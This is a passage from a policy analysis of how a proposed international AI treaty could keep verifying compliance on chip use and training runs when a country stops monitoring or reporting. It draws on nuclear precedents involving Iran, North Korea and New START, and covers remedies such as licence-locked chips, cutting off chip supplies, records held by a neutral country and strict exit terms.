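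Records that the country didn't control during the gap could restore some of the lost knowledge. If a sealed electricity meter showed that the chips had run for only three of the 60 days, they could have performed at most about 5 × 10^23 operations, even with the fast 8-bit arithmetic that Scher's team assumes. That is half the amount required for a banned run, but still above the lower limit for further training of older models. Inspectors could also ask for the hashes of the training logs and rerun parts of the work.

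If no such record survived, the international body would have to assume that a banned model might exist. It could watch for signs of its use, such as a company suddenly offering much better software, but a government could keep the model to itself for years.

### Treating silence as a violation

The simplest remedy is to treat a missing report as a breach. This would be more practical under an AI treaty than under the Biological Weapons Convention, where many governments file no reports.

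The draft agreement would presume that unauthorised AI development that breaks the agreed training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, without requiring proof of the developer's intent. A missing report alone would not trigger this presumption.

A sensible treaty would treat late paperwork more leniently than lost monitoring. A country whose register was a week late could get a reminder and a short extension, as long as inspectors were still at its data centres. If monitoring stopped at a large cluster, the country should have to switch the chips off within hours and let somebody confirm it. A government with an innocent reason for keeping inspectors out, such as a flood or a military emergency, could easily comply.

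The rule would need an exception for countries under attack. After June 2025, Iran could not have guaranteed inspectors' safety at the bombed plants, and the IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. A country in that position could still report where its material was.

### Consequences that need no vote

The draft agreement would let the United States and China each veto any finding of a violation, so penalties might never follow. Automatic consequences would not depend on a vote.

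Scher and colleagues mention the option of building a lock into every new AI chip, but leave it out of their treaty text. The chip would stop working unless several countries regularly renewed its licence. If a country expelled its inspectors, the others would stop renewing the licences for its chips.

The licence would have to expire before a banned run could finish. A five-day licence would stop a cluster of 2,000 H100s just short of one, even with 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 100,000 could finish in three hours, so its licence would have to be shorter than that. With a licence that short, an ordinary network failure could shut down the computers of hospitals and banks. Governments would also hesitate to let a rival switch off their data centres during a war. The locks would also have to be secure against attacks by states, and older chips would not have them.

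A milder version could start sooner. Suppliers could automatically stop sending a country chips, spare parts and software updates when monitoring there stopped. This wouldn't end a training run already under way, but the country would lose more the longer it refused monitoring, and suppliers could resume on the day inspectors returned.

### Sources that don't fail together

Iran's case shows that having many sources isn't enough if one government can cut off most of the information at once. Iran's declarations, the agency's cameras and the inspectors' visits all depended on the Iranian government's consent. Satellite monitoring continued because it didn't require that consent.

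For each important fact, an AI treaty should therefore have at least two sources that the monitored country can't cut off. For the number of chips, these could be foreign suppliers' records and commercial satellite pictures. Finding two sources on what the chips are computing is much harder. Former employees abroad might provide one, but nobody can rely on there being any.

The sources are also more useful together than separately. Satellite operators used New START's notifications to decide where to look and its inspections to learn what they had seen. Meduza's *The last nuclear guardrail falls this week* (2026) quotes the nuclear expert Pavel Podvig, who thinks the treaty's value lay in this system rather than in its caps. Some of that understanding remains useful after inspections end, but it becomes outdated as the other side builds new equipment.

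### Records in neutral hands

Iran could not have withheld the camera recordings in 2021 if a third country had held them. An AI treaty could set up such an arrangement from the start. Monitoring devices would send encrypted records every day to a neutral country, perhaps Switzerland or Singapore, which could store but not read them.

The key could be split into three parts, any two of which would open the records. For an American data centre, the United States, China and the neutral country would each hold one part. Normally, nobody would open the records. If the United States expelled the inspectors, China and the neutral country could open them together and see what the chips had been doing up to that day.

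Storing the records in a neutral country would preserve information only from before the devices stopped sending. The records would have to go out daily, because a camera's storage can be lost with the camera. The host would also have to trust the neutral country not to open the records too early under pressure from the host's rival. Even so, this is probably the cheapest of these remedies, and it would make a sudden break less attractive to a government that had already been cheating.

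### When penalties drive a country out

The strongest argument against harsh penalties is that a country can escape them by leaving the treaty. In the following nuclear cases, inspectors knew less after a country came under pressure than before. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, about a month after the IAEA demanded a special inspection. Iran removed IAEA cameras in 2022 after an IAEA vote criticizing it. In November 2025, after another such vote, it ended an agreement on resuming inspections that it had made that September.

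But the votes against Iran were mild, and Iran had been reducing access for other reasons, including sanctions and the attacks. Restraint doesn't reliably get a country to resume sharing either. The United States responded very gently to Russia in 2023, and Russia never resumed its reports. Russia did say it would keep to the limits, and American intelligence found no large breach, so the restraint may have done some good.

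Penalties are least likely to drive a country out of the treaty if it can end them quickly through its own actions. For example, it could lose the use of unmonitored chips until it lets inspectors return. Sanctions on the whole economy, however, can take years to lift, and a government that expects them to stay has little reason to readmit inspectors.

The draft agreement is also designed to discourage countries from leaving. A country would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under New START, and during that year it would have to hand over its covered chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues could not readily find a past treaty with exit terms as strict as these. If a government gave notice but refused to give up its chips, it could complete about 25 banned training runs on 2,000 H100s before the year ended. Scher and colleagues concede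 that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

The exit terms might work against a country that imports its chips, but they would be very hard to enforce against the United States or China. Scher's team suggests that the two could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them, but neither government is likely to accept either soon. If one of them stopped sharing, the other would be tempted to resume training immediately. It could instead withhold its own reports while keeping to the limits, as the United States did in 2023. That would be riskier with AI than with missiles, because the country that waited might have only weeks to find out what the other was doing.
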